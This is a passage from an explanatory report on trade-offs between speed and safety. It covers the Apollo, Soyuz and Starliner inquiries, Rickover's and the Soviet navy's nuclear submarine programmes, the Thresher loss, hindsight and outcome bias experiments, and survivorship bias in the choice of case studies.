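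Woodfill also thought that a fire on the way to the Moon might have ended the programme. A later fire on the ground could have been nearly as damaging to the schedule. If the same accident had happened in January 1968 and stopped crewed flights for as long, astronauts would not have flown again until October 1969, leaving almost no time for a landing that year. An early fire was therefore better for the schedule than a late one, but NASA could have fixed the same faults without any fire, which would have saved three lives and probably some months.

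### What inquiries can and cannot measure

Inquiries are good at establishing dates and reconstructing decisions, and often at finding causes. But investigators never identified the spark that started the Apollo fire, and Mishin went on believing that workers had packed Komarov's parachute badly. The inquiries also varied in their independence. President Johnson let NASA investigate the Apollo fire itself, and Dmitrii Ustinov, one of the Soviet leaders who had pressed for Komarov's flight, directed the inquiry into his death.

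An inquiry into one accident usually cannot show how often the same shortcut was taken without harm, which is needed to estimate p. According to Smithsonian Magazine, crews had gone through the same countdown rehearsal before every crewed Mercury and Gemini flight without incident. Even if all 16 of those rehearsals had carried the same risk, their safe record would be consistent with a true risk as high as 17 percent (with 95 percent confidence). NASA would have needed about 60 safe rehearsals to show that the risk was below 5 percent. The Apollo capsule also held more flammable material than the earlier ones, so their record was even weaker evidence that the Apollo rehearsal was safe.

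NASA's latest findings on schedule pressure concern Boeing's new Starliner capsule, which Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams flew to the International Space Station in June 2024. Several thrusters failed as they approached, and they briefly lost some control of the spacecraft, but both survived. NASA published its investigation in February 2026. Michigan Public (2026) reports that more than 30 launch attempts had led to "cumulative schedule pressure and decision fatigue", and that investigators called the leadership "overly risk-tolerant".

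According to NASASpaceflight (2026), officials had allowed the propulsion system to operate outside its qualified limits, and engineers had not fully understood thruster problems on earlier uncrewed flights. Because NASA also wanted to keep two different crew vehicles, Starliner and SpaceX's Dragon, officials sometimes put the programme's survival ahead of safety. The investigation did not find the root cause of the thruster failures. Ex Terra JSC's *Report on Starliner Crewed Flight Test Investigation Released* says that engineers were still looking for it 18 months after the capsule returned. NASA had brought Starliner back empty, and Wilmore and Williams came home on a Dragon in March 2025, after nine months on a mission that should have lasted about eight days.

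## A comparison of American and Soviet nuclear submarines

The American and Soviet navies both put nuclear reactors into submarines in the 1950s. The Americans did it first, in January 1955, and say that no accident in their ships' reactors has ever harmed anyone. The Soviet navy followed three and a half years later, and its submarines had about ten serious reactor accidents. People therefore cite the two fleets as evidence that a more careful programme can also be faster, and that speed does not require cutting safety.

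### How Nautilus got to sea in six years

Unlike a reactor, a diesel engine needs air, so the submarines of the 1940s ran on batteries when fully submerged and could sustain high speed for only about an hour. Captain Hyman Rickover, who had run the navy's electrical section during the war, took charge of the American nuclear project in 1948. The following year the navy asked for a nuclear plant that would be ready to install by 1955. Rickover set himself a harder target, a complete submarine ready for sea on 1 January 1955. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer had recently estimated that nuclear warships would take 15 years (Hewlett and Duncan, *Nuclear Navy*, 1974).

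Engineers developing a new power plant for a ship normally start with a test version whose parts are spread out so that they can reach and change each one. They then build a compact version, and design the ship only once that works. Rickover skipped the spread-out version and overlapped the other two stages. His contractors built a complete plant, the Mark I, inside a section of submarine hull in the Idaho desert. Meanwhile, a shipyard in Groton, Connecticut, built the submarine Nautilus around a near copy, the Mark II.

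The navy's own ship designers thought this too risky. In 1950 they compared three schedules.

| Plan | Submarine ready |
|---|---|
| Run the prototype for 4 months, then design the ship (12 months) and build it (36 months) | September 1956 |
| The same steps, compressed | June 1955 |
| Build the ship alongside the prototype | January 1955 |

These plans assumed that the Mark I would be running in the first half of 1952, but it first produced power on 31 May 1953. If the two slower plans had also slipped by a year, the submarine would have been ready in mid-1956 or the autumn of 1957. Nautilus left its dock on 17 January 1955, so parallel work saved roughly 17 to 32 months. A 1970 article from the U.S. Naval Institute puts the saving at two years.

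### Where care and speed went together

The prototype helped with both. Because it had the same dimensions as the ship's plant, workers in Idaho found badly placed pipes and faulty parts in time to correct them on the ship in Groton. Rickover enforced the match strictly, and Idaho National Laboratory's *Proving the Principle* recounts that he once ordered a coffee maker out of the prototype's hull.

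Rickover also chose a fairly conservative design. In the Nautilus reactor, water kept under high pressure so that it didn't boil carried heat from the uranium fuel to a separate supply of water, whose steam drove the turbines. Liquid sodium carries heat better, but it burns in air and would have needed new versions of almost every pump and valve, whereas industry had decades of experience with hot water. Rickover kept a conventional hull shape too. He gave up some performance as a result, because the plant outgrew the planned hull, which widened from 18 feet to about 30.

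Rickover held posts in both the navy and the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that controlled nuclear materials. This let his office settle questions that two offices might have argued over for months. In July 1950, speaking for the Commission, he told the ship designers that the reactor would be ready by July 1953. They agreed that the navy could not be left with a reactor and no hull, and accepted his schedule.

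Rickover's staff checked suppliers' work instead of trusting their certificates. *Rickover and the Nuclear Navy* (Duncan, 1990) describes a steam system with 99 welds that the manufacturer had X-rayed and passed. When inspectors repeated the X-rays properly, 10 percent of the welds met the standard, 35 percent had excessive defects, and the rest were too rough to judge.

The crew of Nautilus studied mathematics, physics and reactor engineering for a year, then helped start the prototype. By the time they joined the ship, they could test its machinery alongside the engineers. Training them earlier did not delay the ship, because it was still under construction.

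It is harder to show that strict inspection saved time. In September 1954 the shipyard found faulty steam pipes in Nautilus and had to tear them out. The ship was only 16 days late, and the pipes could have caused a much longer delay if they had failed at sea. But nobody knows how many of the other parts that Rickover's inspectors rejected would have worked.

### The risks Rickover took

If the Mark I had failed for some basic physical reason, the work on the Mark II and much of the work on the ship would have been wasted. Even a smaller fault could have been expensive to correct, because the prototype's machinery was packed as tightly as a submarine's. But these were mostly financial risks, like paying for vaccine factories before the trials had finished. Rickover was also developing a second type of reactor in case the first one failed.

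Rickover took a different kind of risk in June 1953. Engineers had planned to run the Mark I at full power for 48 hours, then decided 24 would give them enough data. Rickover ordered 100 hours, and the crew plotted an imaginary voyage across the Atlantic on a chart. After about 60 hours, a large coolant pump began making strange noises and some nuclear instruments became erratic. According to Idaho National Laboratory, a condenser tube leaked, radiation appeared nearby, and a steam generator developed small leaks. The generator's water control then failed, and the reactor's power began to fluctuate. The crew halved the power, restored the water level and kept going until they "reached" Ireland, after 96 hours by the laboratory's count.

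Hewlett and Duncan defend the decision, arguing that the trouble was in the steam machinery and the reactor was in no danger. According to the laboratory's history, the leaks did not threaten the staff or the public, but an accident might have made a nuclear navy politically impossible. The extra hours exposed weak parts that engineers could correct in Nautilus, and the "voyage" impressed naval officers. But stopping for repairs before continuing the run would have delayed the ship little, so it seems hard to justify risking the only working prototype to save time.

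### The Soviet reactor accidents

Stalin approved a Soviet nuclear submarine in September 1952, and the first one, K-3, sailed under nuclear power in July 1958. That was almost six years, about as long as Nautilus took. The Soviet Union had a much poorer economy, but it had the advantage of knowing that the Americans had succeeded.

K-3's class, Project 627, was faster than Nautilus. The National Interest's *Russia's First Nuclear Attack Submarine Was a Real Killer* (2017) blames the class's accidents on designers who put performance ahead of safety. Defense Media Network's *Underway on Nuclear Power* also cites poor quality control and a lack of backup systems.

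The best-known accident happened on K-19, a missile submarine, on 4 July 1961. The cooling circuit of one of its two reactors leaked and lost pressure. A reactor's fuel keeps producing heat after shutdown, so it still needs cooling. K-19 had no backup cooling system, and its crew had to build one from spare pipe in intense radiation. They prevented a meltdown, but eight men died within weeks, and Defense Media Network puts the eventual death toll at 14.

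| Submarine | What happened | Deaths | Time out of service |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-19, 1961 | Cooling circuit leaked at sea | 14 | About two years, while a shipyard replaced the reactors |
| K-27, 1968 | Fuel overheated in a reactor cooled by liquid metal | 9 | Never returned |
| K-123, 1982 | Liquid-metal coolant leaked at sea | None | About nine years |
| K-431, 1985 | Reactor exploded during refuelling | 10 | Never returned |

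The figure for K-27 comes from the *Database of radiological incidents and related events* in Johnston's Archive, which also lists 83 people injured. On K-431, workers lifted the reactor's lid too far, pulling out the control rods and starting a chain reaction. According to The National Interest's *Chernobyl At Sea*, 49 members of the clean-up crew later had symptoms of radiation sickness. Radioactive material contaminated about two square kilometres of forest, according to Johnston's Archive, though most of the material decayed quickly.

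### Other explanations for the difference

The number of submarines does not explain the difference in reactor accidents. The Soviet Union built about 250 nuclear submarines, most with two reactors, for a total of roughly 450 reactors. The National Interest counts ten submarines that had nuclear accidents, plus K-11, whose reactor started up unexpectedly during refuelling. Duncan lists 133 American nuclear submarines in commission in June 1985, nearly all with one reactor. If American reactors had been as accident-prone as Soviet ones, these submarines would have had about three accidents on average, with about a 4 percent chance of none. This calculation is rough because it ignores how long each reactor ran.

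Secrecy probably makes the difference look smaller than it was. *Meltdown at Sea*, a press article based on American intelligence reports, counts at least 12 major Soviet accidents but gives few details about many of them. In 2002 the environmental group Bellona asked the Russian defence ministry to declassify its accident records. According to Bellona (2003), the head of the navy replied that he knew of no open sources for such information. Yet a Russian court had already acquitted one of the group's researchers because all his material came from open sources. The Outrider Foundation (2019) describes its catalogue of nuclear submarine accidents in several countries as the first comprehensive one.

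American records are not fully open either. Williams (2026), in *Hyman Rickover and the Legacy of Naval Nuclear Propulsion*, writes that American ships have steamed more than 179 million miles without a reactor accident or release of radiation that harmed people or the environment. He runs the agency that supports the naval reactor programme, and his wording does not rule out smaller leaks. The histories by Hewlett and Duncan were also government projects, written with Rickover's cooperation. But a string of deaths like those on the Soviet boats would have been hard to hide for decades, so the basic contrast is credible.

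Money and industry matter more. In the 1950s the Soviet economy was about 40 percent as large as the American one. Nautilus and its prototype cost roughly $200 million. Rickover could draw on two of the world's largest electrical companies and hundreds of experienced suppliers, so he could reject bad parts and get better ones. A Soviet manager with the same standards might have waited much longer for replacements.

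The Soviet navy also used a wider variety of reactors. The Americans put one design, the S5W, into nearly 100 submarines, so crews and shipyards could learn from each other's mistakes. Land prototypes do not explain the difference. Soviet engineers started one at Obninsk, near Moscow, in 1956, two years before K-3 sailed. Rickover's engineers designed the reactor for the class after Nautilus without a full prototype, testing its core in the old Mark I plant instead.

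Haste may not have caused most of the Soviet accidents. More than half of the well-documented ones happened in port or in shipyards, and several came decades after the race to build the first boat. K-431 was about 20 years old when it exploded. A reference article from EBSCO attributes the submarine accidents of the late 1980s to the general decline of the Soviet military. Accidents caused by poor maintenance and training are not evidence of what a slower start would have achieved.

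### The trouble with Seawolf

General Electric developed Rickover's second reactor type, which was cooled by liquid sodium and went into the submarine Seawolf. The August 1950 schedule called for the boat to be finished in November 1954.

Sodium reacts violently with water, so the designers put a third fluid between them in the steam generators to reveal leaks. The prototype began leaking in the summer of 1955. A year later, a leak on Seawolf helped crack two steam pipes during a full-power run at the dock. The boat completed its first sea trials in February 1957, 27 months late and at reduced power. Rickover had already decided to replace the reactor with a water-cooled one, and Seawolf later spent almost two years in the shipyard for the change.

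The same office, with the same leader and insistence on a land prototype, therefore produced one submarine almost on time and another more than two years late. The choice of coolant was probably the main reason for the difference. General Electric also resisted Rickover's control, which makes it hard to separate the technical problems from the management ones.

Both navies had trouble with liquid-metal coolant. Rickover abandoned it after leaks that killed nobody, and could do so because Nautilus already worked. The Soviet navy used a lead-bismuth mixture in K-27, which had its fatal accident in 1968, and then built another class with the same kind of coolant, including K-123. Those boats were small and extremely fast, so the navy gained performance from the risk, but it did not get a submarine any earlier.

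### The loss of the Thresher

On 10 April 1963 the American submarine Thresher sank during a deep dive off Cape Cod, killing all 129 people on board. It had just left a long overhaul at the naval shipyard in Portsmouth, New Hampshire. In their last clear message, the crew reported "experiencing minor difficulties" and said they were trying to blow water out of the ballast tanks.

A naval court of inquiry concluded that a pipe had probably burst in the engine room, and that seawater had short-circuited electrical equipment, shutting down the reactor. Without the reactor, the submarine could not drive itself to the surface, and its ballast system also failed. When investigators tested the same system on a sister ship, ice blocked the air valves within about 30 seconds.

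The court suspected a silver-brazed joint, in which a melted silver alloy bonds two pipes together. Such joints had already failed on other submarines. Rickover had replaced most of the brazed joints in Thresher's reactor plant with welded ones, but the rest of the boat was outside his authority. During the overhaul, Portsmouth tested 145 older joints with ultrasound and found 20 of them, or 13.8 percent, below standard. It then stopped testing, although the navy's Bureau of Ships had ordered it to check as many as possible. The overhaul was running late, and took more than eight months instead of the expected six or so.

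This is a closer comparison than the one between the two navies, because the same shipyard applied two standards to the same submarine under the same deadline. Witnesses told the court that applying the stricter nuclear standards to the whole boat would have cost too much. Rickover replied that it was cheaper to make a weld properly than to repair it.

The evidence is weaker because no one knows for certain why Thresher sank. Duncan doubts that the crew would have called a leak a minor difficulty if it had been big enough to stop the reactor. The acoustics specialist Bruce Rule later argued from recordings that an electrical failure had stopped the reactor's coolant pumps, with no major flooding beforehand.

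The navy does not count Thresher as a reactor accident because there is no sign that the reactor overheated, and searchers found no radioactivity from it. That is reasonable, but it makes the reactor programme's record look slightly better than it should. If the reactor did shut down, the precautions that protected it may have contributed to the sinking. Rear Admiral John Maurer, who spoke for the submarine force, told Congress that Rickover's rigid restart procedures could have cost the crew vital time. Rickover answered that a captain was free to ignore them in an emergency. He shortened the restart after the sinking, though he said this work had begun years earlier.

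His strict selection of officers may also have had a drawback. He rejected many experienced diesel submariners, and the navy was so short of nuclear-trained officers that it transferred Thresher's captain and second-in-command three months before the submarine sank. Only three of the eleven officers aboard had qualified on the nuclear plant.

In June 1963 the navy set up SUBSAFE, a submarine safety programme. Shipyards had to either weld critical pipes and X-ray the welds or test brazed joints with ultrasound, and they had to keep records of the work. Submarines also received a simpler emergency system for blowing the ballast tanks. A boat could not dive to its full depth until it was certified. The navy lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963. Since then it has lost one, the Scorpion, which sank in 1968 without full certification.

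If a bad joint did sink Thresher, stopping the ultrasonic tests lost the navy more time than it saved. The yard may have saved a few weeks on one overhaul, but the navy then had to restrict and rework its whole nuclear submarine fleet.

### When care saves time

An accident was a greater threat to the American programme than to the Soviet one. Congress and the press followed the American programme closely, and a serious accident in 1953 or 1955 could have stopped it for years. In the net-value formula, D was large, so even a small reduction in p saved a good deal of expected time. The Soviet government could hide its accidents and keep building, and by the early 1970s it had more nuclear submarines than the United States.

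Cutting safety may have saved the Soviet fleet time overall. K-19 was one of eight submarines in its class, so its two years out of service average three months per boat. If the shortcuts put each boat to sea more than three months earlier, the navy gained more service time than it lost to the accident. Nobody has published an estimate of the time saved, so we cannot confidently say that cutting safety failed to save time overall.

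Rickover's example is better evidence for the narrower claim that a well-funded programme can sometimes move faster without giving up safety. He saved time by doing design, testing and training in parallel, which he could do because the government would pay for work that might be wasted. A programme without spare money, good suppliers or a familiar technology would probably have to choose between speed and safety more often, as the delays to Seawolf suggest.

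The case is clearest for individual precautions. K-19's sailors built an emergency cooling line within hours, from pipe they had on board. Designers could have included one from the start with almost no delay.

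## Experiments on hindsight and outcome bias

The designers of the submarine K-19 had to choose among many possible precautions without knowing which one the crew would need. Now that everyone knows the cooling circuit leaked, it is easy to say they should have included an emergency cooling line. Since the 1970s, psychologists have measured how much knowing an outcome changes people's judgments of how likely it was and how good the decision was.

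### A forgotten war with four endings

*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, describes three experiments with students in Israel. In the first, students read a passage of about 150 words on a British campaign against the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. The British commanders were used to fighting on plains, while the Gurkhas were few but brave and knew the mountains. One group was not told how the war ended. Four other groups each read an extra sentence that stated a different ending as fact. All the students then estimated, based on the passage, how probable each ending had been.

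| Ending | Average estimate without knowing the ending | Average estimate after reading that this ending happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 34% | 57% |
| Gurkha victory | 21% | 38% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32% | 48% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12% | 27% |

The British won, but students who read a false ending also rated that ending more likely, by 15 to 17 percentage points. Fischhoff found the same pattern with a near-riot in Atlanta and two psychotherapy cases. In all 24 comparisons, students who read that something had happened rated it more likely than other students did, by an average of 10.8 points. Reading an ending roughly doubled its estimated odds on average, and the effect was largest for the most unlikely endings.

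The ending also changed which facts seemed important. The passage mentioned that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Students who believed the British had won rated this fact 5.8 out of 7 for relevance, while those who believed the Gurkhas had won rated it 4.1.

These changes may be reasonable, because a reader could infer from a British victory that the Gurkhas were weaker than the passage suggests. Fischhoff therefore asked other students to answer as if they did not know the ending. Their estimates were still 9.2 points too high on average. In the third experiment, students guessed what people who did not know the ending had said. Those who believed that the Gurkhas had won guessed that these people had given the Gurkhas a 43 percent chance, but the real answers averaged between 21 and 24 percent.

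People also misremember their own forecasts. In early 1972 Fischhoff and a colleague asked students to estimate the chances of various events during President Nixon's upcoming trips to China and the Soviet Union, such as a meeting with Mao. When the students recalled their estimates weeks or months later, they overstated the ones for events they believed had happened and understated the ones for events they believed had not.

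An error of this size can reverse a verdict. In the earlier example of a hurried medicine, skipping the checks was worthwhile if the added risk of an accident was below 12.5 percent. Suppose that knowing the outcome doubles the odds people think it had. If the risk was really 7 percent and an accident happened, they will remember the risk as about 13 percent and condemn a reasonable decision. If the risk was really 20 percent and nothing went wrong, they will remember it as about 11 percent and approve a bad decision. The distortion is probably smaller after a success, since Fischhoff found that expected outcomes had less effect than surprising ones.

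### Why the replications disagree

Chen, Kwan and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, repeated Fischhoff's second experiment with 890 people and found a moderately large average effect of 0.60 standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary. Seda, Fatori and Batistuzzo (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, repeated the same experiment with 431 Brazilians and found no significant difference. Their pooled effect across all comparisons was 0.12 standard deviations.

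FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists a third attempt from 2024, which also failed. However, its summary has almost the same wording as that of Seda and colleagues and may describe the same data, so there have probably been only two attempts, one successful and one failed.

Chance is unlikely to account for the difference. If Seda and colleagues divided their participants evenly into five groups, each comparison had more than a 95 percent chance of detecting an effect of 0.60. The abstract of *Hindsight Bias* gives a confidence interval of 0.07 to 0.37 for the pooled effect, which doesn't fit the conclusion that there was no difference because it excludes zero. A missing minus sign would explain this.

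The choice of story may matter more. In Fischhoff's second experiment, the Gurkha war story produced an average shift of only about 1 point, compared with about 12 for the other three. He attributed this to sampling error, but a replication that relied on the Gurkha war would be testing the story that gave his weakest result. Brazilian readers may also have understood the story differently from the people Chen and colleagues tested.

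Small changes in the question can also have large effects. In *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, people who knew the ending initially gave it an average probability of 59 percent. When the researchers then asked the same people to judge from foresight, as if they did not know the ending, their average fell to 49 percent, about what people generally said under foresight instructions. If one team's instructions separated hindsight from foresight more clearly than another's, that could have removed most of the effect.

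Hindsight bias may also be several different things. *Hindsight Bias* (Roese and Vohs, 2012), a review of a field with more than 800 papers, distinguishes between misremembering a forecast, believing that an event had to happen, and believing that one could have foreseen it. These do not always change in the same direction. In *Older and younger adults’ hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, people's memories of their expectations shifted towards what had happened, but they rated the outcome as less foreseeable and less inevitable than before. The bias is probably real, given how many studies have found it, but its size in one experiment is a poor guide to its size elsewhere.

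### Judging the same decision by its result

Outcome bias can occur even when everybody agrees on the risk. Baron and Hershey tested this in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988) by telling people the exact probabilities. In one story, a doctor decides to operate on a 55-year-old man with a painful heart condition. The operation would raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 percent of patients die from it. The patient survives in one version of the story and dies in another.

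The operation was a good bet on these figures. If survivors live to 70, it offers a 92 percent chance of gaining five years and an 8 percent chance of losing ten, for an average gain of 3.8 years. On a scale from −3 (inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct), the 20 students in the experiment rated the decision 0.85 on average when the man survived and −0.05 when he died. Baron and Hershey asked eight of the students whether the result should have counted. Seven said no, though they had given higher ratings to decisions that turned out well.

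In another experiment, people rated a man's choice between a guaranteed $200 and an 80 percent chance of $300. They rated his choice of the gamble higher if he won, and his choice of the guaranteed $200 higher if they learned that the gamble would have lost. People therefore judge a decision partly by what the alternative would have produced, which matters when historians disagree about what a slower programme would have achieved.

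A card game gave the clearest example of people rewarding luck. Participants imagined another student drawing cards for both of them, with a red card winning $20. The student drew first from a deck with an unknown number of red cards, then switched to an ordinary deck. Switching was sensible after a black card, which made the unknown deck look worse, but unwise after a red one. Yet when the student switched unwisely and won both draws, 13 participants became more willing to let the student choose for them and one became less willing. When the student switched sensibly but lost both draws, three became more willing and 12 became less willing.

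*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the heart-surgery experiment online with 692 people. Each person read only one version, so nobody could compare the two. The decision's average rating was 1.78 after a success and 0.68 after a failure. The effect of the outcome was 0.77 standard deviations when the patient had made the decision and 1.10 when the doctor had. It was 0.64 among people who said that outcomes should not count, but this group had only 44 people, and the true figure could plausibly be between 0.21 and 1.08. Nobody rated the decision without knowing the result, so the experiment cannot show whether success raised the ratings or failure lowered them.

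These experiments used invented decisions, but *Looking back on the London Olympics* (Blank, Diedenhofen and Musch, 2015) asked 282 people in Britain and Germany about a real one, the 2005 choice of London to host the 2012 Games. Two weeks after the Games ended, people who thought the Games had gone well also tended to think the decision had been good (the correlation was 0.46 in Britain and 0.36 in Germany). People who thought the success had been foreseeable also rated the decision higher, but this was a separate effect, so correcting hindsight bias might leave outcome bias in place. The study does not prove that the result changed anyone's opinion, since people who had always liked the idea of a London Olympics may have rated both the Games and the decision highly.

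### When a result is good evidence

Most participants in the 2023 replication thought that outcomes should count. Outside the laboratory, that view has some merit, because historians don't know the exact risk that a government took. Baron and Hershey accept that a result can then be evidence about the risk and about what the decision-maker knew. For example, someone who knows only that a space shuttle accident happened can reasonably begin by suspecting a bad decision.

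Bayes' rule shows how strong this evidence is:

odds afterwards = odds before × (chance of the result under one theory ÷ chance of it under the other)

Suppose a historian thinks it equally likely that a government took a 1 percent risk or a 20 percent risk of an accident.

| Result | Chance if the risk was 1% | Chance if the risk was 20% | Probability afterwards that the risk was 1% | Probability afterwards that the risk was 20% |
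|---|---|---|---|---|
| No accident | 99% | 80% | 55% | 45% |
| Accident | 1% | 20% | 5% | 95% |

Before the result, the odds were even. A safe result multiplies the odds in favour of the lower risk by 99/80, or about 1.24, which raises its probability only from 50 percent to about 55 percent. An accident multiplies the odds in favour of the higher risk by 20. The historian would need about 14 safe results in a row to become as confident of the lower risk as one accident makes them of the higher one.

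A single success is therefore weak evidence of whether a gamble was wise. Nautilus's prototype survived Rickover's 100-hour run, but that hardly shows whether the risk was small or large. Likewise, the swine flu pandemic feared in 1976 never came, but that outcome was almost as likely if the chance of a pandemic was 20 percent as if it was 2 percent.

An accident is much stronger evidence, but the conclusion still depends on what the historian believed beforehand. If the historian put the chance that the government had taken the larger risk at 10 percent, an accident raises it to 69 percent, not 95. There is still a 31 percent chance that the government was careful but unlucky.

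Even if we knew the exact risk, we could not tell from that alone whether the decision was good. If the time saved justified a risk of up to 25 percent, the government was right to go ahead whether the risk was 1 percent or 20 percent. If officials had good reason to believe the risk was 1 percent when it was really 20 percent, the accident shows that their estimate was wrong, but not that they should have known better.

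Roese and Vohs point out that learning from an outcome is useful for future decisions, but that it is an error to use the outcome to judge someone who could not have known it. NASA was right to treat its booster joints as more dangerous after Challenger was lost. The loss alone was not enough to establish that the managers had known enough to stop the launch. To establish that, the inquiry needed the engineers' advice from the evening before.

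### Experts on the Cuban missile crisis

In 2001 the psychologist Philip Tetlock and the political scientist Richard Ned Lebow published studies of how specialists in history and world politics judge whether events could have gone otherwise. Specialists who were confident in a general theory tended to reject "close calls" that threatened it, even though experts might be expected to do better than students because they know how uncertain events looked at the time. Someone who believes that nuclear weapons reliably prevent war, for example, has a reason to think that the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 was never likely to end in war.

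Tetlock and Lebow also asked experts how likely a peaceful ending had been at each stage of the crisis, and how likely a more violent one had been. The two answers should add up to 100 percent. Some experts first considered the violent endings in detail, such as conventional or nuclear fighting that stayed in the Caribbean or spread beyond it. This made violence seem more likely, and their answers added up to more than 100 percent. Experts who were more open to alternatives were more prone to this error.

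Imagining alternatives to what happened can therefore make the outcome seem less inevitable, but it can also make too many alternatives seem likely. A historian could describe ten ways Britain might have lost the Battle of Britain without showing that defeat was probable. The statistical study of the battle avoided this mistake by not assuming a single figure for Britain's chances.

### Remedies

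Fischhoff's review, *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), reports that warning people about hindsight bias has "no discernible effect", though helping them reconstruct what they or others saw at the time might reduce it.

The best-known remedy for hindsight bias is to argue for the opposite outcome. In 1988 the psychologist Hal Arkes and colleagues gave neuropsychologists a case history with several possible diagnoses. Some learned which diagnosis was supposedly correct, then estimated the probabilities they would have given without knowing. Those who first had to write down a reason for each possible diagnosis showed less hindsight bias. Roese and Vohs also recommend considering other explanations. They report that the bias is stronger when events form a clear chain of causes, because the outcome then seems obvious.

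An inquiry could use this method by asking its members to write the report they would have produced if the gamble had succeeded. For Soyuz 1, that report might have praised Mishin for ignoring an overcautious engineer. The exercise might show which criticisms depended on the crash, but it would not show how large the risk was.

Asking two separate questions may also help, as the fall from 59 to 49 percent suggests. Investigators could first say how dangerous the decision looks now, then how dangerous it looked when it was made. This takes little effort, but an experiment with a short story does not show that it would work on someone who has spent months studying an accident.

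People can check written forecasts later instead of relying on memory. Officials in 1976 never wrote down a probability for the pandemic, so nobody can know how much its failure to arrive influenced later accounts of what they had expected. Even written plans may not remove hindsight bias completely. The psychologist Mark Rubin quotes a 2026 study that tested whether scientists who registered their plans in advance were less prone to it. The researchers found no support for this, and suggested that psychologists had overestimated how general the bias is.

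### From students to historians and inquiries

Historians spend years on a subject, rather than the half hour that students spent in these experiments. They can also read what people wrote before the outcome, and colleagues criticise their conclusions. These differences should reduce hindsight bias. However, historians also build detailed explanations of why things happened, which can increase it, and they often rely on accounts by people who knew the outcome. The dissertation *I knew it all along* found that more biased people write more distorted accounts, and that reading such an account can make the reader more biased too.

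Experiments with mock jurors more closely resemble the work of an inquiry. In 1995 Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski asked people whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding. About three-quarters of those who did not know what would happen thought a flood was too unlikely to justify the cost. Most of those who knew that a flood had followed judged the city negligent for not paying. An instruction designed to counter hindsight bias made no significant difference.

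These experiments give good reason to suspect that inquiries into accidents are too harsh, and that people are too generous to hurried programmes that succeeded, such as the vaccine programme of 2020. But they cannot show that any particular inquiry was wrong, and Fischhoff's figure of 10.8 points cannot be used to correct an inquiry's findings. Some decisions that look reckless in hindsight also looked reckless at the time. The Soyuz engineers knew about three failed tests, and biologists published their warnings about DDT before it went on general sale.

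Dated documents are therefore the best protection, but hindsight can still affect which ones people notice. Most large projects produce many warnings, and after an accident the one that came true stands out. Before Soyuz 1, the engineer who objected was worried about the heat shield, but the parachutes failed. If the heat shield had failed, he would probably be remembered for predicting the accident, and the decision to ignore him would look much worse, even though the managers would have had the same information.

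The statistical estimate of Challenger's risk came closer to avoiding this problem. Because it used only the records of earlier flights, it would have been the same if the shuttle had landed safely. But the statisticians chose to study how cold affected the O-rings because they knew what had destroyed the shuttle.

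## Survivorship, near misses and the selection of famous cases

Historians usually choose which programmes to study by how they ended, much as the statisticians chose Challenger's O-rings. Conclusions drawn from these cases can be wrong even if each account is accurate.

### How the record misleads in both directions

Suppose governments start 100 rushed programmes. Thirty succeed, 20 end in disaster, and 50 achieve nothing and are forgotten. Later writers know of only the first 50, so haste seems to succeed 60 percent of the time instead of 30, and to end in disaster 40 percent of the time instead of 20. This is survivorship bias, the error of drawing conclusions from only the cases that lasted or became known.

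Selection can also make haste look worse than it was. A fatal accident often leads to an inquiry that publishes testimony and documents, whereas a hurried programme that succeeds without incident may leave little public record. If writers know of all 20 disasters but only five of the successes, the success rate among the cases they know is 20 percent. If they know of ten successes, it is 33 percent, which happens to be close to the true rate.

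Secrecy hides other cases. The Soviet government did not publicly acknowledge the Nedelin explosion until 1989, so for decades Western writers had only rumours of it. The American military has long said that there have been no more than 32 serious accidents with its nuclear weapons. In *Interview with Eric Schlosser* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2023), the journalist argues that this list contains errors and omits important events. Records he obtained under freedom-of-information law mention at least 700 "significant" accidents and incidents between 1950 and 1968, though many were minor. Chatham House, a British policy institute, says that governments often play down the accidents they do disclose.

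### Learning from the firms that survived

In *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management* (2003), Jerker Denrell, who studies organisations, described a similar problem in business. Managers learn from firms that still exist, and books and the business press mostly cover the successful ones. Risky practices can therefore seem to improve performance even when they do not.

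For example, suppose 100 cautious firms each earn 5 percent a year. Another 100 firms gamble, and half of them earn 35 percent while the other half lose 25 percent. The gamblers' average is also 5 percent. But if the losers close, anyone who studies the remaining firms will find that gamblers earn seven times as much as cautious firms.

The same thing happens inside firms, according to an article from the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2004). Firms promote managers whose risks paid off, and ambitious juniors may then copy risks that ended other people's careers. Denrell thinks statistical methods could correct for the missing data, but psychological biases keep people from using them.

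Governments and their archives usually survive failed programmes, so historians can often find failures that would be lost in business, but only if they search for them.

### A list of American missions

D'Souza and colleagues wanted to know which problems suit a programme like Operation Warp Speed, so they made a table of earlier American "missions". They asked the chatbot Claude 3.5 Sonnet for important government projects with a tangible goal and a deadline. They then removed entries that were obviously not missions, such as the New Deal, and kept only projects that cost more than $1 billion in 2023 dollars.

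Seven innovation programmes remained: the Manhattan Project, Apollo, the Space Shuttle, GPS, the Strategic Defense Initiative, the Human Genome Project and Warp Speed itself. Six produced roughly what they set out to build. The seventh, the Strategic Defense Initiative, spent $63 billion on space-based missile defences that never entered service.

D'Souza and colleagues do not present this as a success rate. They concede that choosing missions is subjective and that any criteria would wrongly include or omit some programmes. But the errors probably favour successful programmes. People have written far more about Apollo than about abandoned projects, so a chatbot trained on their writing is likely to name famous projects, especially when asked for "important" ones.

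A selection of cases can also leave out a failure for a good reason. The table's four infrastructure projects include the Panama Canal, which a French company had tried to dig first. The company spent about as much as the Americans later did, lost perhaps 20,000 workers, mostly to disease, and went bankrupt. Because the table covers American programmes, the French attempt appears only in a note about costs.

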